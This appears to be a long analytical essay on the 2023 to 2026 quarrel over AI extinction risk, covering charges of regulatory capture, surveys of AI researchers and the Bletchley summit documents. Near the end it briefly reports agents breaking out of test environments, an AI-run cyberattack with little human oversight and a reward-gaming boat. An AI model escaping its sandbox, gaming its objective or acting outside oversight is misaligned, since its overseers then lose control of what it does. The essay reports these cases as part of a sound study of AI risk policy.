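Hinton answered Ng the same day. He had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, and he called his departure "a datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory." According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research. Hinton's departure is a good answer to the charge that the warnings were a corporate invention, but it does not address LeCun's claim about how other people used them.

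Hassabis denied to CNBC that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of what LeCun had written. He thought AI posed three kinds of risk: present harms such as deepfakes, misuse, and the difficulty of controlling more advanced systems. He did not want governments to wait until "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening" to start discussing the last. CNBC also reported that DeepMind was closely advising the British government before the summit. This gave the company an unusual opportunity to influence policy, though Sunak's caution about new laws suggests that it had not persuaded him to adopt licensing. Elon Musk wrote in reply that the danger was "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars", not a start-up in a garage.

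In London, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, called the fears a "moral panic" like earlier ones about radio, video games and the bicycle. He said that the people issuing warnings were in a "Dutch auction", each trying to outdo the last. He also recalled predictions from ten years earlier that self-driving vehicles would by now have replaced truck drivers, whereas America had a shortage of drivers. His examples show that people have often worried needlessly about new technology, but not how often such worries prove wrong, because he chose only cases in which they did. Ng made the same argument more carefully at a US Senate forum in December, conceding that the internet and social media had also brought "significant downsides".

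### How fear could close the market

The theory behind the charge is much older than the dispute. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

1. Warnings of extinction make politicians want to act.
2. Politicians act by requiring developers to obtain a licence.
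3. A licence brings costs that are much the same for a small developer as for a large one.
4. Small firms and open source developers give up, which leaves the market to the large firms.

Ng told the senators that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them (Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*). TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* made the same case in November, pointing out that large companies have compliance departments and start-ups don't. According to the article, the company leaders may not be consciously trying to block competition, but they probably wouldn't be upset if that were a by-product.

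To establish the first two steps, a critic would need to show that officials cited the warnings when they proposed licences. Sunak had cited the May statement, but to support a testing institute, not licences. President Biden's executive order came closer to licensing, but it required the developers of the largest models to report to the government, not to apply for permission. Ng complained that the order judged a model's risk by the amount of computing used to train it, which he compared to regulating electric motors by their horsepower.

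The third step depends on the details of the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licence costs £5 million a year. A company with revenue of £10 billion would pay 0.05% of it, while a start-up with revenue of £20 million would pay 25%. Now suppose that only models costing over £100 million to train need a licence. The start-up can't afford to train such a model, so it pays nothing. Musk made roughly this point. Whether licensing protects large firms therefore depends on the threshold and on whether officials lower it later.

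The fixed cost matters less for open-weight models, however. If the licence requires a developer to monitor its users, or to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, no developer that publishes its weights can comply, however rich it is. A threshold that exempts start-ups wouldn't help much either, because an exempt start-up may have built its product on Meta's weights and would lose access to Meta's next model. This seems the strongest form of LeCun's worry, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about motives.

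Showing that a rule benefits large companies is also not enough to prove capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so a critic has to show both. Aircraft certification is expensive and protects established manufacturers, yet few passengers would want to abolish it. If AI licences prevented a disaster, the public could gain even though OpenAI gained as well. To prove capture, a critic therefore has to argue that the danger is small or that the licence wouldn't reduce it, which brings the argument back to the scientific dispute.

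Ng proposed an alternative that would spare small firms. Regulators would focus on applications, such as medical devices, instead of the underlying models, and demand more from companies with more users. A chatbot company with 100 million users would have to disclose much more than a research project with 100. This works well for misinformation or biased lending, where the harm grows with the audience, but badly for a model that can break into a hospital's computers, because a single malicious user could cause the harm.

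### What the companies had asked for

The best evidence for the charge in 2023 was Altman's testimony to the US Congress in May. Altman, the head of a leading AI laboratory, said that AI needed a regulatory agency and mandatory licensing for companies (UTS, 2023), the policy that Ng was attacking. Altman signed the extinction statement the same month.

Google also had a plausible reason to want fewer open competitors. DailyAI quotes a leaked Google memo from earlier in the year, whose writer said open developers were doing things "with $100 and 13B params that we struggle with at $10M". But the memo shows only that someone at Google was worried about these competitors, and it does not connect the worry to anything Hassabis said about safety.

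On actual laws, companies often wanted less regulation. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. In most of the 17 interviews, the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three experts discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it. One argued that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry doesn't apply to "billion-dollar training runs". Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured by industry.

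One former congressional staffer did describe something close to Ng's ladder, in which a large company might want the government to write its existing practices into law, so that it would spend little more itself while its competitors had to catch up. The sample is small and the researchers found some interviewees through people they knew, so the results are only a guide to informed opinion. Citing other research, Wei and colleagues report that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. They add that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

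A clearer test came in 2024 with California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have placed binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. If the leading laboratories were using fear to obtain strict regulation, they should have welcomed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Defenders of the charge can reply that the laboratories may have wanted a different strict law, perhaps a federal one they had helped write, but this makes the theory much harder to test.

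### Who gained from which position

Hinton had more of a financial interest in AI than his reply to Ng suggests. Courthouse News reported in May 2023, soon after he left Google, that he had invested in Cohere, an AI company. But if Hinton was issuing warnings to help his investment, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, did not welcome them, because he thought that talk of extinction was unproductive and harmful to practical policy.

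Many of the academics who gave warnings had no comparable stake. Bengio and Russell worked at universities, as did many others who signed the May statement. Academics also have incentives, including grants and attention, and some receive money from technology companies. But these incentives don't clearly favour one side, since a professor can become famous by dismissing a danger as well as by warning of it.

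The behaviour of the largest companies fits the charge poorly. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven in a New Yorker profile that November. Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. By the end of 2024, Musk was the only serving head of a technology giant who had explicitly warned of extinction. The lack of such warnings from the others isn't conclusive, because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and Google owned DeepMind, so both could have gained from rules that the laboratories' leaders requested. But if warning of extinction were simply good business, more chief executives would probably have done so.

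Altman's history also fits the theory poorly. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, when he had a very valuable company to protect, he said he didn't think people would all go extinct. Ng later suggested another incentive that may explain the early warnings better. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, he wrote that some entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, on the reasoning that anything powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot.

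Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, called belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" and said that large technology companies were using it to promote their products and strengthen their position. Her criticism does not depend on whether believers are sincere, because a company can make money from a sincerely held belief.

The same questions apply to the people who made the accusation. LeCun worked for Meta, which gained from open models. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want its models to become something like Android, Google's phone operating system, with outside developers building on them and Meta earning money from additional services. It also noted that LeCun was eminent enough to choose his employer and may have started Meta's open policy himself. Ng's investment firm, AI Fund, backs AI start-ups, which benefit from cheap open models and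 light regulation. TheWrap quoted Garry Tan as saying that people warning of doom could be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms". Tan heads Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups and so also depends on them.

Cédric O, a former French minister known for criticising the technology industry, co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act, according to two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed. When O joined LeCun, Hinton, Ng and Tegmark in another public quarrel in November 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus remarked that O had arguably "pulled a 180" on regulation (Marcus, in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation.

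Wei and colleagues therefore question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly self-serving ones from people in business. They cite LeCun and Altman as examples. An exemption that a company obtains for its own models may also be regulatory capture if it leaves the public less safe. *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed*, a December 2023 Associated Press report carried by The Star, described technology leaders on both sides as lobbying for rules that would favour them.

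### How much to discount an interested witness

A person's interest in making a claim is a reason to give their testimony less weight, and a listener can work out fairly precisely how much less. The listener first estimates how likely the person would be to issue a warning if the danger were serious, and how likely if it were not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the listener's earlier odds that the danger is serious by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after hearing the warning.

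Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a danger is serious. The table shows what the minister should think after hearing from one of five people. All the numbers are invented.

| Who speaks | What they say | Chance they would say it if the danger is serious | Chance they would say it if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Minister's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
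| Scientist with no stake | "It is serious" | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |
| Executive who gains from fear | "It is serious" | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Executive who would warn regardless | "It is serious" | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| Executive who gains from openness | "It is not serious" | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 14% |
| Sceptical scientist with no stake | "It is not serious" | 10% | 60% | 0.17 | 4% |

For the first executive, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1.5:4, a probability of about 27%. The interest has removed most of the warning's value. An executive who would issue the warning whether or not the danger was real leaves the minister's estimate at 20%. The warning would lower the estimate only if the executive were more likely to give it when the danger was imaginary than when it was real, and a profit motive alone gives no reason to expect that. Showing that Altman had an interest can therefore at most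 cancel the value of Altman's testimony, and the minister still has to consider what Hinton and Bengio said.

The minister should also avoid counting the same interest several times. If three executives gave independent warnings, each with a ratio of 1.5, the estimate would rise to 46%. But executives who compete in the same market, talk to the same people and would benefit from the same law are not independent, so the estimate should be closer to 27%.

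Arguments differ from testimony because a listener can check them without trusting the speaker. Ng accepted this, writing in the 2024 letter that people's motives are "hard to guess" and that arguments about the substance "ultimately carry the most weight". He had also tried to supply such arguments in his Senate statement, which includes a rough estimate that the risk of a rogue AI causing extinction is one in ten million over a century.

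### Accusations since 2025

Anthropic became the main target of this charge. In 2025 it reported a large cyberattack carried out by an AI system with almost no human oversight, and Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, called for tougher regulation. LeCun responded that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten people into rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic did have an interest in the story, but a year later Britain's cyber security agency, which had no models to sell, also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

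By the summer of 2026 the requests for regulation were far more detailed than Altman's had been in 2023. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes plans that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published within five weeks. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could immediately block the release of a model. Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries. Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. Under his plan, laboratories would at first voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

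These plans make the second step of the capture argument much easier to document, since the heads of all three laboratories now want an authority that can keep a model off the market. Axios points out that their companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through certification, which would be much harder for start-ups and open source developers. But the proposals target only the most powerful models, and Anthropic and OpenAI were the first companies to suffer from American intervention, when Washington restricted or delayed access to their models that summer. Hassabis's proposal seems the most exposed to capture, because the organisation he wants would depend on the industry for its budget and so have an obvious reason not to annoy it.

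Critics made the opposite complaint about Anthropic in October 2026, after Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* gives the main objections. The government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

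LeCun had accused Anthropic of seeking rules that were too strict, and safety advocates now accused it of seeking rules that were too weak. Both accusations could be true if Anthropic wanted strict rules for open models and lenient ones for its own, but a critic would have to cite terms in the bill that treated the two differently. The safety advocates alleged the kind of capture that most of the experts had feared in early 2024.

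Ng has kept to his position, with one concession. In March 2026 he again accused big AI companies of exaggerating dangers to block open competitors, while saying that he respected people who sincerely fear extinction (The Batch's *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*). Later that year he acknowledged in *Qwen3.7 Max Challenges Google for Third Place* that "this time round, there is actually a legitimate risk" (Ng, 2026). He thought this would make over-regulation harder to resist, because lobbyists would have a better argument.

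Companies on the open side have also continued to lobby. In July 2026, Nvidia and other large technology firms urged American policymakers not to ban open source models, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run these models, so it gains when their use spreads, no matter who develops them.

Meta became less committed to openness. In a public letter of July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". OpenAI and Anthropic had long given much the same reason for keeping their models closed. According to The Batch (2026), Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025, was the last leading open-weight model from an American company until Nvidia produced one in March 2026.

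LeCun kept his views after leaving Meta, so it is hard to argue that he held them only because Meta paid him. It is similarly hard to argue that Hinton voiced his fears to help Google. But LeCun still has a stake in the debate, because his start-up's approach competes with large language models.

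## What surveys show about expert opinion

Open letters like the May statement and the joint statement can't show what share of a profession agrees with them, because signatories select themselves and call for something different in each letter, and nobody has defined who belongs to the profession.

Suppose that, in a field of 40,000 researchers, 3,000 sign a letter warning that AI could cause human extinction and another 3,000 sign a rival letter calling the danger imaginary. The table shows four very different divisions of opinion that could produce this result.

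| Believe the warning | Reject it | No firm opinion | Believers who signed | Rejecters who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 8% | 75% |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 4,000 | 36,000 | 0 | 75% | 8% |
| 3,200 | 3,200 | 33,600 | 94% | 94% |

Anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5% of researchers may believe the warning. Narrowing that range requires knowing how readily each side signs letters, which cannot be determined from the letters.

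The size of the AI research field is also uncertain. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) drew about 21,800 names for its survey from a single year of papers at six leading conferences and journals. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) counted 165,226 people who had posted a paper in four AI-related categories of a preprint archive over about four years. Not all of the joint statement's 1,821 signatories were AI researchers, but if they had been, they would have made up 8% of the first group or 1% of the second.

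### The rival letters of 2023

The joint statement and the May statement on extinction were two of several texts that year. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published a letter calling for a pause in AI development. On 24 October, Bengio, Hinton and others warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous AI systems in a short paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. A week later, just before the summit, a group of Western and Chinese scientists published a statement after a meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford.

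| Text | What it asked for | Whose names it carried |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March) | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Anyone who signed online |
| Extinction statement (May) | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Scientists and public figures |
| *Managing AI Risks* (October) | A third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use, and stronger government oversight | About two dozen co-authors |
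| Western and Chinese scientists' statement (October) | A third of research budgets for safety, and compulsory registration of models above a certain level of capability | Scientists and governance experts from several countries |
| Joint statement (October) | Global priority for openness | 82 named people, then the wider public |

The Western and Chinese scientists came closest to contradicting the joint statement, because they wanted registration to cover open-source copies and derivatives of powerful models. A person could still sign both texts without contradiction, since registration is not a ban and the joint statement's signatories had not rejected every rule for open models.

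The warnings also shared many of their most prominent signatories. Bengio and Russell signed all four, so adding up the signatures would count each of them four times. *Managing AI Risks* includes the names of the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, neither of whom was an AI researcher. It is better judged as a paper, by its arguments, than as a petition. The Western and Chinese scientists' statement showed that some senior researchers in two rival countries shared the concern, which more signatures from California would not have shown.

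### The survey nearest the summit

A survey avoids some of these problems because the researchers choose whom to contact, ask everyone the same question, and record the answers of people who disagree. Grace and colleagues, several of whom worked at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to people who had published in 2022 at the six venues. They sent most invitations on 15 October 2023 and closed the survey on 24 October, eight days before the summit opened. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. Participants could claim $50 or donate it to charity.

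The results came out in January 2024, too late for anyone at Bletchley to cite. An earlier round from 2022 was available, but fewer than 170 people had answered each of its questions on extinction.

In 2023 each participant received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". All participants were also asked, more generally, to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table's last column comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

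| What respondents estimated | Answers | Mean | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome of such machines is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

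The often-quoted 5% estimate therefore covers extinction as well as outcomes in which humanity survives under the permanent control of machines.

In the second row, people who were asked the narrower question, about losing control of AI, gave a mean answer 3.2 percentage points higher than those who were asked the broader one. This is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Chance doesn't easily explain the difference. The phrase "inability to control" may have brought a vivid scenario to mind, which people then judged more likely.

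The medians exaggerate this effect. Many people answer such questions in round numbers like 5% and 10%. The share giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, but because it passed one half, the median doubled from 5% to 10%. Headlines about a 5% risk and a 10% risk could therefore reflect nearly identical distributions of opinion.

In the first row, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. On the general question, one in ten respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 25%, while 42% of respondents gave it less than 5%. A minister who asked what experts thought could accurately have been told 5%, 9%, 16% or 19%.

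### Comfort for both sides

Grace and colleagues also reported findings that LeCun and Ng could have cited. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. More than half said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Of eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043, the median respondent gave less than even odds to only one, taking actions to attain power, which is consistent with LeCun's argument that AI would have no drive to dominate.

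Among respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Seventy per cent of all respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Thirty-five per cent preferred slower AI progress, 38% preferred faster progress and 27% preferred the current pace.

Other surveys of the period produced lower numbers, though each asked something different. The journal version lists several:

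- In 2019, 524 machine-learning researchers gave a median of 2% to an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI.
- In 2022, 327 researchers in computational linguistics said whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. About 36% agreed.
- In a 2022 forecasting exercise, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%.

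These differences matter only for some policies. In the earlier example with invented costs, a cheap testing programme was worthwhile if the probability of disaster exceeded 0.1%, and an expensive restriction was worthwhile if the probability exceeded 2%. Testing would therefore be worthwhile at either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the 5% from Grace and colleagues, but the restriction would be worthwhile only at 5%.

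### How far to trust the numbers

Since 85% of those invited did not respond, the results could in principle be very misleading. If all the nonrespondents would have given less than 10% on the first question, the true share giving at least 10% would be 7%. If they would all have given 10% or more, it would be 92%. This range is almost as wide as the one for the two imaginary letters.

The survey is better because its designers tried to stop people from selecting themselves by opinion. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, and the payment gave people without strong views a reason to take part. Most groups the researchers could compare responded at similar rates, and more than 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so they were not mainly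 activists. Some respondents did have known positions, including Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Both agreed to be named, but each was one respondent among thousands.

A public event on AI risk at Harvard suggests what can happen without such precautions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers asked their audience a version of the first question before the event. The mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The surveys differed in other ways, including their dates and a small change in wording, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are unlikely to be typical.

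Critics have objected more to the questions than to the sample. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume machines would outperform people at everything. This criticism is fair for the general question but weaker for the three questions on extinction, which did not include that assumption and received answers that were, if anything, higher. O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having a special ability to predict the future and hides how uncertain they are.

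Grace and colleagues partly agree. They warn that their participants are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and their results give another reason for caution. The median forecast for when machines could do every task better than people was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Since the wording of a question can move a forecast by almost 70 years, the difference between a 5% and a 7% chance of catastrophe means little.

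The researchers and their funders also had a stake in the subject. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on reducing extreme risks from AI, paid for the work, and one of the senior authors, Jan Brauner, was also an author of *Managing AI Risks*. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and published the data, so a sceptic can check it, though a biased choice of questions would be harder to correct afterwards.

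### What worries researchers most

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London seems at first to contradict all this. In the summer of 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but they analysed responses from only about 4% of those invited.

In one survey, respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). The researchers call the result a corrective to the attention existential risk receives in the media and policy.

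The UCL survey is a good corrective to the idea that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. But it measures their priorities, while Grace and colleagues measured the probabilities they assign. If 100 researchers each thought there was a 5% chance of catastrophe and a near certainty of widespread fraud, all of them might name fraud as their priority. For that same group, the UCL team would record 0% for existential risk, and Grace and colleagues would record a median of 5%.

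The two surveys agree quite well where they overlap. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information ranked first, and 86% of respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh out of eleven.

The UCL figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn’t tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling AI or aligning it with human values. That category accounts for 4.0%, and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Together, the three categories account for at most 8.4% (less if some answers fell into more than one), which is below the figure for malicious use. Karanam's subtitle,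 "Our survey suggests not", still goes too far, because people who named one concern may have had others.

Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 54% of researchers surveyed saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. Tech Brew also notes that the team conducted the survey before "reasoning" models arrived, and AI agents that can finish a day's programming came later still.

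### Why they disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk. Field wrote to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. The answers fell into two clusters. One group regards AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that someone can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group expects advanced AI to behave like an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. This division is close to the dispute between LeCun and Bengio, so a sizeable group of experts seems to share each man's view.

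The camps were less opposed than the public quarrel suggested. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both, a sensible position that few open letters express.

Field also tested how well respondents knew the ideas they were rejecting. About 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument about instrumental goals that Bengio and Russell used against LeCun. The least worried respondents knew the least about such concepts, and Field concludes that explaining the basic ideas better would help.

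That may be right, but the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a median of 9% among those who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. The same two explanations apply there. Field's more worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance. Field's sample is too small to settle the matter, since the comparisons between professions include no more than about ten safety researchers, most of whom came from one fellowship programme.

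In the newest large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants usually see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts saw AI as a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they included staff of government AI safety institutes and risk managers at large companies. Such people know a lot about AI risk, but many chose the field because they thought the risk mattered, so their ranking of dangers is more useful than their view of whether AI is dangerous at all.

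### What researchers think about open release

Far fewer surveys have covered openness, the joint statement's subject. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether "Advanced AI models should be open-source", and most researchers agreed. This is the best evidence that the signatories had wide support in the profession, but it is hard to interpret because the UCL team deliberately left "open source" undefined. One person may have been endorsing published weights and another published code. The team also did not ask whether respondents would answer differently about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

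In a 2019 survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers which parts of their work they should share. While 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. The other 78% did not necessarily oppose releasing models, since "always" is a demanding standard, but most respondents evidently did not think that the norms of open science extended automatically to weights. A majority, 59%, also supported some review of possible harms before publication.

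Two polls from around the time of the summit show how easily a sponsor can get an answer it likes. OpenUK, which represents the open technology industry, announced on 31 October 2023 that 83% of business professionals thought open AI models were important for transparency and security. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for safeguards on AI, commissioned a survey of American voters and found that they opposed open-sourcing powerful models by two to one (AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*). Both results may be accurate. People like transparency and dislike giving strangers powerful technology, and each sponsor asked about one of these.

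None of these surveys asked AI researchers whether public access to highly capable models makes those models safer, which is the joint statement's central claim. Claims in 2023 of an expert consensus for or against it were therefore guesses.

### When agreement is evidence

Even a perfect survey would only show what researchers believe. Scientists have agreed on things that were false, so their agreement needs something more before it counts as evidence of truth. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. The competing explanations are that the researchers share a bias, for instance, or have united against a common enemy. Miller, a philosopher of science, gives three conditions that help to rule these out:

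1. **Social calibration:** the researchers mean the same things by their terms and apply the same standards of evidence.
2. **Apparent consilience of evidence:** several different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, as thermometers, shrinking glaciers and rising seas do for global warming.
3. **Social diversity:** the people who agree have different backgrounds and interests, so no single bias is likely to explain their agreement.

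Experts did not agree on the probability of extinction in 2023, so there was no consensus to test against these conditions. The middle half of the answers to Grace and colleagues' first question spanned 19 percentage points. Experts came closest to agreement on the much weaker claim that the danger deserved more research, which 70% supported.

The surveys did not share a definition of advanced AI. Grace and colleagues defined it as outperforming humans at every task, and Field as outperforming them at scientific research, while the UCL team asked about AGI without defining it. The gap of almost 70 years between forecasts for "tasks" and "occupations" suggests that researchers were not picturing the same thing even when they had a definition. By 2026, governments and companies had common tests of what models can do in areas such as hacking, so people who disagree about the future can at least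 agree on a score. They have no comparable test for how likely a system is to escape human control permanently.

The evidence was also narrow in 2023, when the case for extinction risk relied mainly on reasoning about instrumental goals, supported by small examples such as the boat that crashed to score points. More evidence has since come from a wider range of sources. Companies have reported agents that broke out of test environments, government testers have measured rapid gains in AI's hacking ability, and a national cyber agency has seen criminals use AI. Together, these findings indicate that AI systems are becoming more capable and that some act in ways nobody intended. Extinction risk is still an inference from this evidence, and the two camps that Field describes would make that inference differently.

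The worried side came closest to meeting the condition of diversity. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was 5% in both universities and industry, which is hard to explain if companies had simply invented the concern. It was also 5% among people with first degrees from North America or Europe, and 10% among those with first degrees from Asia. However, all the respondents had published at the same six venues, and people trained in one discipline can share its blind spots.

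*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) shows why Miller's conditions are needed. Researchers put the first question from Grace and colleagues to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. By a simple count, this is the strongest recorded consensus on AI risk. But the models learned from much of the same text, probably including coverage of the survey itself, so their agreement may reflect little more than shared training data. For human opinion, the researchers had to use answers from October 2023 as the comparison.

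## How the summit's documents recorded the disagreement

Ministers went to Bletchley without a good recent survey of AI researchers, and the government had given conflicting impressions of what experts thought. According to LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines*, Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, warned in September that people could lose control of AI and that governments ignored "this expert consensus" at their citizens' peril. Sunak made no claim that strong in his October speech.

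The UK Government consulted businesses, academics and charities at 24 events and last updated its record of them on 31 October, the day before the summit. Officials wrote that participants broadly agreed with the choice of risks for the summit, but that the range of views suggested "a lack of clarity and consensus" about the risks and about what the technology could do.

Both attitudes appear in the documents of the next three days, partly because their authors were speaking for different people.

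| Text | Date | Whose view it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November | 28 countries and the European Union |
| Summaries of the first day's roundtables | 1 November | Points that British officials had discussed with each session's chair |
| Safety-testing statement | 2 November | Ten countries, the European Union and nine developers, in the British chair's words |
| Chair's Summary | 2 November | The British government as host |
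| Summaries of the second day's roundtables | 3 November | Points that British officials had discussed with each session's chair |

None of these texts reports the opinion of experts as a group. Reporters could not attend the roundtables, as Computer Weekly noted, so the British summaries are the main public account of what people said there. Ian Hogarth, who led the government's AI taskforce, told participants that there was "a wide range of beliefs in this room" about how certain and severe the risks were.

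### The Declaration and its draft

The United States and China were among the countries that endorsed the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In its strongest sentence, the declaration warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most advanced models. It did not define catastrophic harm or estimate its likelihood, and it did not use the words "extinction" or "existential". It also did not mention open source or open models.

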